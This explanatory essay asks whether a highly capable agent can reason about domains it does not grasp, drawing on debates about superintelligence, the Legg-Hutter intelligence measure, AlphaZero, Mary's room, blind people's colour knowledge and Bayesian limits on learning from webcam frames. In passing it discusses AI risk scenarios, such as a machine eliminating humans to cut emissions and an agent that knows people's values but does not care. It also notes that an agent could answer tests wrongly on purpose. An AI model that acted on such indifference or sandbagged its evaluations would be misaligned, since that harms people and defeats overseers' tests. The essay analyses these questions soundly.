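# Can a highly capable agent reason about domains it does not understand?

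## The question and the distinctions it needs

An agent is a person or machine that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. A domain is a body of questions with its own facts, concepts and standards of success, such as chess, colour or ethics. Most agents do much better in some domains than in others; an excellent surgeon may be terrible at chess. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether an agent could be extremely capable overall and still understand almost nothing about some domain, and about whether a good description of the domain would give the agent that understanding. In AI research, the disputed domain is usually human values, meaning what people care about, including what they would endorse on reflection.

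The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks it is a confusion to suppose that a machine could be clever enough to outwit people and yet fail to grasp what they want. In a public debate on AI risk, she discussed a stock example in which a machine told to fix climate change decides to get rid of humans because they are the source of the carbon emissions. She argued that a machine smarter than humans in every respect would have enough common sense to see why people had made the request. She called the mistake the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", a phrase that *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, an essay on her argument, traces to Richard Loosemore in 2012 or earlier. The essay replies that goals and knowledge are different things, so a machine could understand what people meant without having the goal of doing it.

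Mitchell and her critic are partly talking past each other, because the machine in the story could have gone wrong in several ways. It may never have learned that people want to stay alive, it may have learned this but failed to connect it with the request, or it may have made the connection and not cared. Telling the machine more about people would help if it was ignorant, but not if it was indifferent.

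### Five ways to fail

Chess shows how these abilities differ. A player knows a fact when she can recall that bishops move diagonally. She has a concept when she can pick out a kind of thing and think about it, such as a pin, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. She draws an inference when she works out from the rules and the position that a certain move will lose her queen. She understands the position when she sees why the move is bad and can spot the same danger among different pieces on another board. Caring about winning is separate from these abilities, since a parent can see the best move and still play a worse one to let a child win.

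The difference between knowing and inferring is a matter of degree. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge retrieval as recalling relevant information with little or no transformation, and reasoning as deriving information through intermediate steps such as calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing state. It places tasks along a continuum because most need both. Understanding requires more than a large store of facts. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) considers in passing whether a library is intelligent because it contains a lot of knowledge, and concludes that information nobody can use effectively is better called data.

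An agent can fail in a domain in at least these five ways:

- Missing knowledge is failure that ends once someone supplies the relevant facts.
- Missing evidence is failure that remains because the available data fit several answers equally well.
- Missing concepts means that the agent cannot yet formulate the right possibility, so it never comes up for consideration.
- Missing reasoning ability is failure that remains when the agent has the facts and the concepts, and these settle the answer.
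- Missing concern is knowing the right answer and having no motive to act on it.

Missing evidence is easy to confuse with missing knowledge. Legg and Hutter give the example of continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone says 10, following the rule that the number in place k is 2k. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. This polynomial equals 2k + 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), whose second term is zero in each of the first four places and 48 in the fifth. With a different constant in front of the product, the fifth number can be anything.

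The four numbers do not rule out these alternatives, however clever the agent is. It has to rely on a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. People generally prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits, a habit known as Occam's razor, and here it leads them to 10. An agent that guesses wrong was missing knowledge if somebody has the fifth number and could reveal it, but missing evidence if the four numbers are all that anyone has. The diagnosis therefore depends on what the agent's informants could find out as well as on the agent.

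### The briefing test

A low score in a domain does not show which failure produced it. Wang and colleagues point out that a science question may require recalling a fact and then making several inferences, and the overall score is the same whichever part went wrong. Legg and Hutter similarly note that standard intelligence tests for people mostly measure what a person knows and can do at the time, so they may give a low score to someone who learns fast but has had little schooling.

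One remedy is to ask the agent the same questions under three conditions: with no briefing, with the relevant facts, and with both the facts and the steps of reasoning, but not the answer. Each condition needs a fresh copy of the agent, or a comparable agent, so that it can't remember an earlier attempt. A briefing is one kind of description, which is something people tell an agent about a domain or about the agent's own situation, as opposed to what it learned earlier or can observe.

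In an invented example, an agent answers 100 questions about the inheritance law of a country it has never encountered. It gets 20% right with no briefing, 70% with the statutes, and 90% with the statutes and an outline of the argument. On the simplest reading, missing knowledge accounts for 50 of the lost percentage points and missing reasoning ability for 20, which leaves 10 unexplained. Some of those last 10 questions may involve statutes that conflict, which would be missing evidence. Others may depend on a legal concept that the briefing used but never explained, which would be a missing concept.

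Other errors may be plain slips. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a way to isolate these in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The model gets a dictionary that pairs keys with values and, at each turn, the keys to look up. It only has to fetch the values and keep a running sum. Since the model has both the knowledge and the plan, the remaining errors are errors of execution, which can accumulate over a long task.

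Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the middle condition in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They had one model answer a science question and write out its reasoning. A second model broke that reasoning down into single facts, which they call knowledge ingredients, and the model under test received the question together with these facts. Because they can give different models the same ingredients, any differences that remain between the models are hard to attribute to access to facts. They also varied the amount of reasoning instead of the facts, collecting questions that a model got wrong with a small reasoning budget and right with a large one. When people inspected a sample of the wrong answers, they attributed 90% of them to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

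But the subtraction in the invented example is crude, partly because an agent may know a fact and fail to recall it. Li and colleagues found that supplying facts could raise a model's score even when the model already knew them. Similarly, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made factual recall reliable by strengthening a model's own rare correct answers, without adding new knowledge. Some of the 50 points could therefore come from facts the agent already knew.

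The unbriefed score is also not a pure measure of knowledge. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compares models with their written-out reasoning on and off. Reasoning improved their recall, and questions that needed several steps gained no more than simple ones. Most of the benefit came from recalling related facts along the way, but even meaningless filler text helped. An agent that reasons badly may therefore seem to know less than it does.

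A briefing can provide more than missing facts. If it includes an explanation of what a "reserved share" of an estate is, the agent also learns a concept, so any gain in score can't be attributed to the missing facts alone. A briefing that contains twelve statutes out of two thousand also shows the agent which twelve matter, and working that out is often the hard part of reasoning. The ingredients in Li and colleagues' experiment presumably provide some of this help too, since they come from another model's attempt at the same question. An examiner can check how much the selection helps by mixing the relevant statutes with irrelevant ones and seeing how far the score falls.

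Outlining the argument for the agent makes the same problem worse, because the agent may complete the last line without following the rest. A better check is to give it a new case that calls for the same reasoning, without an outline. Success on the new case is some evidence of understanding. Failure is also ambiguous when the agent has the facts, because it may have ignored them. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes fall back on what they remember from training even when the text they are given contains all they need.

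The test is least useful for detecting missing concern, because an agent can answer every question correctly and still act against all of its answers. It might even answer wrongly on purpose. To detect missing concern, somebody has to watch what the agent does when its choices have consequences.

### Two meanings of "capable"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field, including scientific creativity and "general wisdom and social skills". Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, one cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 definition similarly requires performance far beyond that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". If the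 bar is lowered to human level, "capable" means human-level or better in nearly all domains.

Legg and Hutter tie capability to success. After surveying definitions by psychologists they settle on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

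- Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number.
- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and yields the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that fixes how likely each observation and reward is, given the history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
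- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the weighted results.

The agent learns its goal only through the reward signal. Legg and Hutter chose this over telling the agent what to do because they thought it too much to assume that an agent understands language. They note that direct explanation is not very effective even with a dog or a cat. Their measure gives narrow agents low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, scores very low because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue fails in all the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions brought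 reward scores higher.

The weights are a numerical form of Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which looks at decisions under missing data, welcomes the attempt to link intelligence to decision-making across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. Legg and Hutter defend the weights by arguing that infinitely many environments cannot all be weighted equally, so some have to count for more. In practice, no program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a workable test does not follow easily from the definition.

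Each of these two definitions partly answers the opening question without any evidence about machines. If the definition includes "general wisdom and social skills", a superintelligence with no understanding of people is a contradiction in terms, and Mitchell is automatically right. The 2014 wording is looser, because "virtually all" allows exceptions, which might include human values. Bostrom also left room for gaps in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper on motivation, where he wrote that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain".

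Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, permits a very high score alongside total failure with people. An environment whose shortest description takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so an agent that fails in it completely loses at most a millionth of a point. Anything as intricate as human society would need a far longer description. People turn up in many environments, and a blind spot about them would lower the agent's score in each, but most of those environments are presumably complex and count for little. Even the best possible agent under the formula, which Legg and Hutter call AIXI, can be ignorant. It too starts from a prior and has to learn from experience which environment it is in, so it could still guess wrong after seeing only 2, 4, 6, 8.

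Some of the public argument over machine intelligence is a disagreement over this choice of definition. In another debate, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Mitchell argued that a machine that used up the universe's energy on a simple errand would lack common sense and so could not count as superhumanly intelligent. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an essay on the exchange, suggests that Russell used "intelligent" to mean able to influence the future flexibly in service of many goals, while Mitchell used it to mean something like friendly or helpful. That seems right about Russell but less fair to Mitchell. Her stated point was that an intelligent machine would understand what people really mean, and it could do that without being friendly to them, just as a swindler can understand his victims.

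Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a similar double meaning in arguments about AI risk. Whether it undermines Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal) is a dispute about concern. They also raise a doubt about knowledge that no definition of intelligence can settle. They suggest that very great skill at reaching goals would seem to require an understanding of the world that includes other agents and their intentions. If so, a machine that outwits people must have learned a good deal about them.

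That is a claim about how skill carries over from one domain to another, and one can test it without defining capability. The test is to list the domains in which an agent acquired its skill, leaving out the one in dispute, and then measure how well the agent does in the disputed domain, with and without a briefing. Results can vary widely between agents, as Legg and Hutter's chess example illustrates. They say that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

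## Reasoning from a description alone

If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov could start preparing as soon as he heard the new ones. He would use a description to reach answers it doesn't state. A small puzzle shows how this works. A doctor, a baker and a teacher live in three houses in a row, one in each. The doctor lives somewhere to the left of the baker, and the baker does not live at either end. Who lives on the right?

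The solver starts by interpreting the terms. "Left" has to mean left as seen from the street, or from another agreed place, and "somewhere to the left" allows for a house in between. She then builds a model of the things and relations in the description, perhaps by sketching three boxes. The baker must go in the middle box, which leaves only the left one for the doctor. From this she derives that the teacher lives on the right. Finally, she checks the completed row against each sentence of the description.

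The check catches slips in the derivation but not misunderstandings. A solver who pictures the row from behind, when the puzzle's writer described it from the street, gets the mirror image of the right answer. Her answer still passes the check because she misreads "left" the same way when solving and when checking. A description can also allow several answers. Without the clue that the baker doesn't live at an end, three arrangements fit.

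### Complete descriptions

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Its rules fix every legal position, every legal move and the winner of every finished game. The best move in any position therefore follows from the rules, but nobody can work out most of these moves because there are too many positions to examine. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on AI and games, puts the number of positions at 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Go has even more.

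The designers of Deep Blue and later chess programs got around this by building in features of a position that human grandmasters had worked out. Nobody found features that worked well enough for Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned from databases of human games instead, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing only against itself.

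AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a board position and puts out a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The network's parameters, θ, start out random. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. These favour moves that it has tried less often, moves to which the network gives a high probability, and moves that have led to good forecasts. The program then picks its move with probabilities π, which are proportional to how often the search visited each one. When the game ends, the rules determine the actual result z. Training adjusts θ to reduce this quantity:

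l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖², with the sum running over the possible moves

The first term penalises bad forecasts. If the network forecast 0.2 and the game ended in a loss, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to the search's, and the third uses a constant c to discourage very large parameters. The search looks ahead, so its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses. Training the network to match them improves it, which in turn improves the search.

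AlphaZero's training for Go took 34 hours and 21 million games, which were generated by thousands of specialised chips. In matches of 100 games each, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40 at Go and won 90 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, losing 8. Against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. Silver and colleagues also found that during training AlphaZero had discovered each of the 12 openings most popular with human chess players. Evidently, much of what people had learned about openings could be worked out from the rules.

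But AlphaZero's engineers supplied the rules as a working program, so it did not read them as a person would. The program could produce the position after any move, recognise the end of a game and score it, which made it a simulator as well as a description. AlphaZero could test any plan and get a correct result, millions of times over, using only computing time.

A verbal briefing rarely comes with anything like this. An agent that reads a country's inheritance statutes does not get a court that will rule on 21 million invented wills. It can imagine how a judge would rule, but the imagined rulings will repeat any misreadings of the statutes, so they can't reveal those errors. A good programmer who reads the rules of Go can build the simulator herself because the rules are short and exact, but few other domains have rules like that.

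### From a few truths to the rest

In *Constructing the World*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a compact description of the world could in principle be enough to work out everything else about it, as the rules are for Go. His scrutability thesis is roughly that ideal reasoning can derive all truths from a limited class of basic truths. Rudolf Carnap attempted something similar in 1928. According to a review of Chalmers's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carnap started with logic and a single relation between experiences, and hoped to define every other meaningful term from these.

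Chalmers accepts that Carnap's definitions failed, but he thinks that the reasoner can do without them. People can often tell from a detailed account whether a driver was negligent, for example, though few could define negligence. What the thesis requires is that the reasoner could know, without any further evidence, that if the basic truths hold then the answer does too. The version that Chalmers mainly discusses has a base called PQTI:

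- P is the physical truths, including the laws of nature and what would have happened in other circumstances.
- Q is the truths about conscious experience, such as how a particular headache feels.
- T is a "that's all" clause, which adds that the world contains nothing beyond what the rest of the base implies.
- I is the indexical truths, such as which of the people described is you and which moment is now.

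T and I are easy to overlook. T is needed because a list of what exists does not rule out ghosts if the list might be unfinished, and I is needed because a perfect map is of little use to someone who can't find herself on it. To illustrate the thesis, Chalmers imagines a "cosmoscope", a device that stores the base and lets the reasoner zoom in on any scene, as on an online map.

An ideal reasoner needs enough memory for a description of every particle, enough time to think it through, and freedom from error. It also has to grasp the concepts in the base and in the question. Such a reasoner would play perfect Go after reading the rules once, whereas AlphaZero needed millions of games to play very well. The thesis is about what follows from a description. No one could write that description, and an agent with limited time may recover only a little of what follows from it.

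Moral truths are a hard case because a description of an act can include the lie and the victim's distress without including the fact that the act was wrong. Chalmers claims that moral truths are scrutable on every plausible theory of what they are. For example, if what is right depends on what people would approve of on reflection, a reasoner who knew everything about people could work out what is right. If there are no moral truths, there is nothing for the reasoner to miss. The difficulty is greatest if moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks or feels, because the reasoner then has to discover by thought alone which facts make an act wrong.

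Marcus William Hunt, in *Unscrutable Morality* (2020), objects that Chalmers conflates the claim that moral truths follow from PQTI with the claim that they follow from the nonmoral truths. A moral truth might follow from the nonmoral truths but depend on one that PQTI leaves out. Hunt also thinks Chalmers mishandles moral sensibility theory, which ties moral truths to the responses of people with a suitable moral sense. In hard cases generally, Chalmers can deny that the question has a definite answer, assume a more powerful reasoner, or add truths to the base. Adding moral truths would rescue the thesis, but whoever wrote the description would then have done the moral thinking for the reasoner.

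### Mary and the colour red

PQTI contains truths about experience as well as physics, and philosophers disagree about whether it needs both. In 1982 Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned all the physics of colour and everything about how eyes and brains respond to it, but she has never seen red. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew every physical truth, he concluded that some truths are not physical, and that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

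*The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifies nine controversial assumptions in arguments of this kind. One is that Mary could have learned the complete physical truth inside the room. Another is that she gains information when she leaves. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow denied this and argued that she gains only abilities, such as imagining red or recognising it by sight. On their view, she is like someone who has read everything about bicycles and then learns to ride one, gaining a skill but no new facts.

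*The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument* (Raymont 1999) defends Jackson against this reply. The reply seems to have trouble with very fine shades. Someone looking at one exact red knows what it looks like, even if a minute later she can neither picture it nor pick it out from similar shades. Jackson later became a physicalist and said in 2023, "I no longer accept the argument", although he still thinks physicalists need to take it very seriously.

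Whether or not physicalism is true, Mary could do a great deal from inside the room. She could predict which fruit a stranger will call red, explain why drivers notice red signs, and catch a witness lying about the colour of a car. She might fail to name the colour of an unlabelled card when she first sees one. Her books don't give her the experience of colour, or perhaps some abilities that come with it, but she still knows the subject very well. The story doesn't show how much of this a real learner could get from ordinary talk, because Mary has far more information than anyone could have.

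### What people born blind know about colour

John Locke thought that a person born blind could learn that marigolds are "yellow" but might take the word to refer to their texture. He also wrote about a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Marina Bedny's research group at Johns Hopkins University has tested Locke's view with adults blind from birth.

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested 20 blind adults, 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and 35 more sighted adults online. Participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture or colour, and picked the odd one out by shape from sets of three. If blind people mainly memorise what sighted people tell them, they should do best on features that are easy to put into words. If they mainly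 infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, they should do best on features that animals of the same kind share, such as feathers on birds.

The team measured how easy each feature is to describe by calculating how often two words would match if picked at random from all the words sighted people used for their piles, counting repeats. The first column of figures below gives the results. The other two give the average correlation between each person's piles and those of the sighted group, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

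| Sorted by | How often descriptions match | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The groups agreed least about colour, the easiest feature to describe. On shape, the hardest to describe, the difference between blind and sighted participants was small enough to be chance. This counts against memorised descriptions as the main source of blind people's knowledge. Their mistakes are consistent with inferring an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked for the odd one out among a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65% of sighted participants picked the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs, while 63% of blind participants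 picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes worked better than looking. A majority of blind participants said correctly that sharks have scales, which are very fine, while most sighted participants said skin.

The poor results on colour may have other explanations. Kim and colleagues concede that people may talk less about the colours of animals. They also can't fully rule out Locke's explanation, that blind people can connect the word "round" to things they have felt but have nothing to connect to "white". *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, a later study of how blind people associate words with the senses, cites the 2019 results as one reason to think that blind people's knowledge of the visual world remains limited. That is a fair description of the scores, but sorting animals by colour tests both knowledge of particular facts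 and an understanding of colour.

The group's next study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), asked blind and sighted people to name the colours of objects and, separately, to reason about those colours. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that 20 blind and 19 sighted adults took part and that the experiments covered 54 familiar objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones.

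The reasoning questions gave very different results. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups gave high ratings to natural things, such as two bananas, and to manufactured things whose colour has a function, such as two stop signs. They gave lower ratings to things like cars, whose colour is a matter of taste. When asked whether two people would use an object in the same way, both groups rated manufactured things higher than natural ones, so they were not just assuming that natural things are more uniform in every respect.

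Participants could have picked up some of these answers from conversation about bananas and cars, so Kim and colleagues also asked them to imagine exploring a remote island with its own language, tools and ecology, and to reason about invented objects found there. *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, from Neuroscience News, gives the example of a spiky green gem the size of a hand. Participants judged whether another one would also be green. Blind and sighted people gave nearly the same pattern of answers. With real objects, the blind group had drawn a slightly weaker contrast between natural things and things like cars, but this difference was not clear with the invented ones.

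The two groups also gave similar explanations when the researchers asked why objects have the colours they do. According to Barratt, around a third of each group said natural things are just that way, and a similar number described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For things like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and about a quarter cited visibility. All the sighted participants said polar bears are white, to blend in with the snow, but quite a few blind participants said they are black, to absorb heat and stay warm.

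The polar bear answer is wrong, but it is a sensible guess from someone who knows that polar bears live in the cold and that dark surfaces absorb heat. The person is missing a fact that one sentence could supply, and otherwise reasons well about the domain. Locke described nearly the opposite, blind people who learn the facts but lack the understanding. But none of these questions tests for what Mary lacked, since a person can answer all of them without knowing what yellow looks like.

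Brain scans suggest that blind and sighted people also reach their similar answers in different ways. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of research on how concepts depend on the body, describes an experiment in which both groups judged the similarity of colour words. Brain activity reflected how similar the colours were in a visual area for sighted people and in language-related areas for blind people.

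### What language models recover from text

A language model trained only on text is a more extreme case than a person born blind, because it has no hearing, touch or smell either. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to estimate how many colours an object is likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, and having many colours would help only one object in each pair serve its purpose. One pair was a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and another was fruit candies and mild painkillers.

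Blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. The blind group's estimates also tracked how useful it would be for each object to have many colours about as closely as the sighted group's did. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children, and colours grab their attention, while sighted people tended to mention books they owned.

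GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of about 0.5 with those of people in both groups, so text evidently contains much of the relevant information. But the model's pattern of answers was different. Hauptman and colleagues point out that it correctly calls aardvarks brown and axolotls pink, which are arbitrary facts that blind people often don't know. A few of its estimates were also far off. Its estimate for scrapbooking tape was 4.75 standard deviations above its own average, while sighted people's estimates were slightly below theirs.

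Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons from an object's purpose or relies on a vast memory of similar sentences. The model's own explanations are poor evidence either way. For example, it justified its estimate for instruction manuals by writing that most manuals it had "seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text, although it had never seen one. Invented objects like those on the imaginary island would be a better test, because memory helps less with them.

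Accurate descriptions can mislead if they cover unusual cases more often than typical ones. Hauptman and colleagues cite a study in which some smaller language models called bananas green, apparently because writers mention a colour more often when it is unusual. This may also be part of the reason blind people know few animal colours.

Xu and colleagues asked more broadly, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, which features of human concepts language models can recover. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to separate what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses and movement. In research of this kind, people rate words, often from 0 to 5, on features such as how strongly they associate each word with sight, touch or the movement of a body part. Researchers then give a model the same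 instructions and compare its ratings with the human ones.

Models did worse at rating words' associations with the senses and movement than the colour studies might suggest. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a 2026 paper on similar ratings, cites Xu and colleagues as evidence that models may struggle to judge these associations for single words, and calls this consistent with the idea that a lack of sensory experience limits how well models represent concrete words. But the task also requires a model to use the rating scale as people do, and a model could know a lot about velvet and still give it a touch rating unlike theirs.

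A later study by Wu and colleagues makes a purely sensory explanation harder to accept. They trained models further on some of the human ratings, and the models improved substantially. The models may already have had most of the relevant information from text and needed to learn how people express it on the scale, or the ratings may have taught them something new about the words. Either way, the models improved without seeing or touching anything, although the ratings came from people with sensory experience.

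## Missing evidence and missing concepts

Language models learn from text by people who have already observed the world. An agent with only raw observations must find the patterns itself. It may fail because the observations fit several theories equally well, or because it never thinks of the right theory.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate how much a very intelligent agent could learn from a little data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), stars begin to flicker, one every second, and each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The people of Earth, whose average IQ is 140, read the flickers as binary digits. After about seven weeks they have 4,194,304 digits, which form a 512-by-256 grid with 32 digits in each cell.

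After studying this one grid for ten years, scientists have two leading theories. One is that the grid is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a simulation in which each cell changes according to a fixed rule about its neighbours. Then a second grid arrives, which fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects but looks nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. The third grid shows how the movements speed up or slow down, which forces a major revision. By the fifth, new grids look almost exactly as the scientists expect.

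Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple with only a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration".

In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal accepts that the first few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, points near the middle of its image would move farther than points near the edge, which would suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that the apple's speed was changing. But later frames would add less and less, and frame 2,001 of a steady fall would add almost nothing.

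titotal's main objection is that thinking of a theory is much easier than having grounds to believe it. A monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's law of gravity without having deduced anything. An agent that can run through every short equation will have Einstein's on its list before it sees any frames. If Yudkowsky meant only that the agent would have thought of Einstein's theory, he was right, but the frames of the apple contributed little. titotal took him to mean that the frames would make Newton's theory highly probable and give Einstein's a decent chance. Yudkowsky's wording falls somewhere between these two readings.

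### When the odds don't move

Bayes' rule makes the difference between listing a theory and believing it precise. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives the version for comparing two hypotheses, A and B, in the light of some evidence E:

posterior odds of A to B = (probability of E if A is true ÷ probability of E if B is true) × prior odds of A to B

The posterior odds are the odds after the agent takes E into account, and the fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

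Suppose an agent compares two explanations of the falling apple. The first is that masses attract each other and an enormous mass lies somewhere below the picture. The second, one of several rivals that titotal lists, is that the camera and the apple are in a spaceship accelerating upwards, so the floor rises to meet the apple. The agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against mass attraction, because that explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple.

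Both explanations predict exactly the same frames, so the likelihood ratio for each frame is 1. After one frame the odds are 1 × 1/1,000, and after a million frames they are still 1 to 1,000. More intelligence does not help, because 1 is the correct ratio. (Einstein took the fact that a person in a closed room can't tell these two situations apart as a starting point for general relativity.)

A tiny difference between the predictions would change this. If each frame had a likelihood ratio of 1.00001 and the frames were independent, a million of them would multiply the odds by about 22,000, and mass attraction would be favoured 22 to 1. So a supporter of Yudkowsky could hope for faint traces of gravity in the frames. For instance, mass attraction implies that two apples in view should drift towards each other.

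titotal worked out how far they would drift, for apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives the force:

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing this by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal's figure is 2 × 10⁻¹², apparently because he left out the division. In ten seconds each apple moves ½ × 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 10² metres, or about 1.3 nanometres, roughly the width of 13 hydrogen atoms. That is more than he thought, but no webcam could show it, so his conclusion still holds.

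Averaging over a huge number of videos probably wouldn't help either. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the gravitational force between the apples. Averaging would eventually cancel out a breeze that pushed in random directions, but two apples side by side also change the flow of air between them, which might draw them together very slightly. An agent that has never heard of wind has no way to separate this pull from gravity.

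Yudkowsky acknowledged limits of this kind. He wrote that a new bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Thirty ideal bits could single out one hypothesis among a billion. A picture contains millions of bits, but most of them repeat each other or are about other things. titotal compares this to photographing a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, where a 400-megapixel camera is hardly better than a toy one.

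Yudkowsky's best defence is that an image has clues to physics in places where a person wouldn't look. The existence of apples and webcams is some evidence about the laws of nature, since many possible laws would not permit either. titotal answers that the pictures of an apple and some grass in his post were computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. An agent that has seen only pictures can't assume that they are photographs. This weakens the clues, but they still have some value because the laws of nature must also allow for the existence of someone who can make computer graphics.

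### What a preference for simplicity can do

If the evidence can't separate two theories, an agent's choice between them depends on its prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was meant to suit any subject. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, explains it by imagining a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feeding it a program written by flipping a coin for each bit. The prior probability of some data x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

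M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

Here l(p) is the length of program p in bits. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, each extra bit halves the weight, so the formula includes every program that fits the data but gives more weight to shorter ones. To predict the next bit, the agent compares M for the data followed by a 1 with M for the data alone.

Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that this method's predictions converge on the right ones for any sequence a computer could generate. He also proves a bound on the loss of a predictor that mixes the forecasts of many others. A forecast's loss is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of one bit and a forecast of 1/4 has a loss of two. If one predictor in the mixture starts with a weight of w, the mixture's total loss never exceeds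 that predictor's by more than −log₂ w bits, however long the sequence. For a weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most ten bits.

Neither result helps the agent work out why the apple falls. The guarantees apply to predictions of what the agent will see next, and the mass attraction and accelerating spaceship explanations predict the same observations. An agent could predict apple videos perfectly forever and still be badly wrong about what an apple would do on the Moon.

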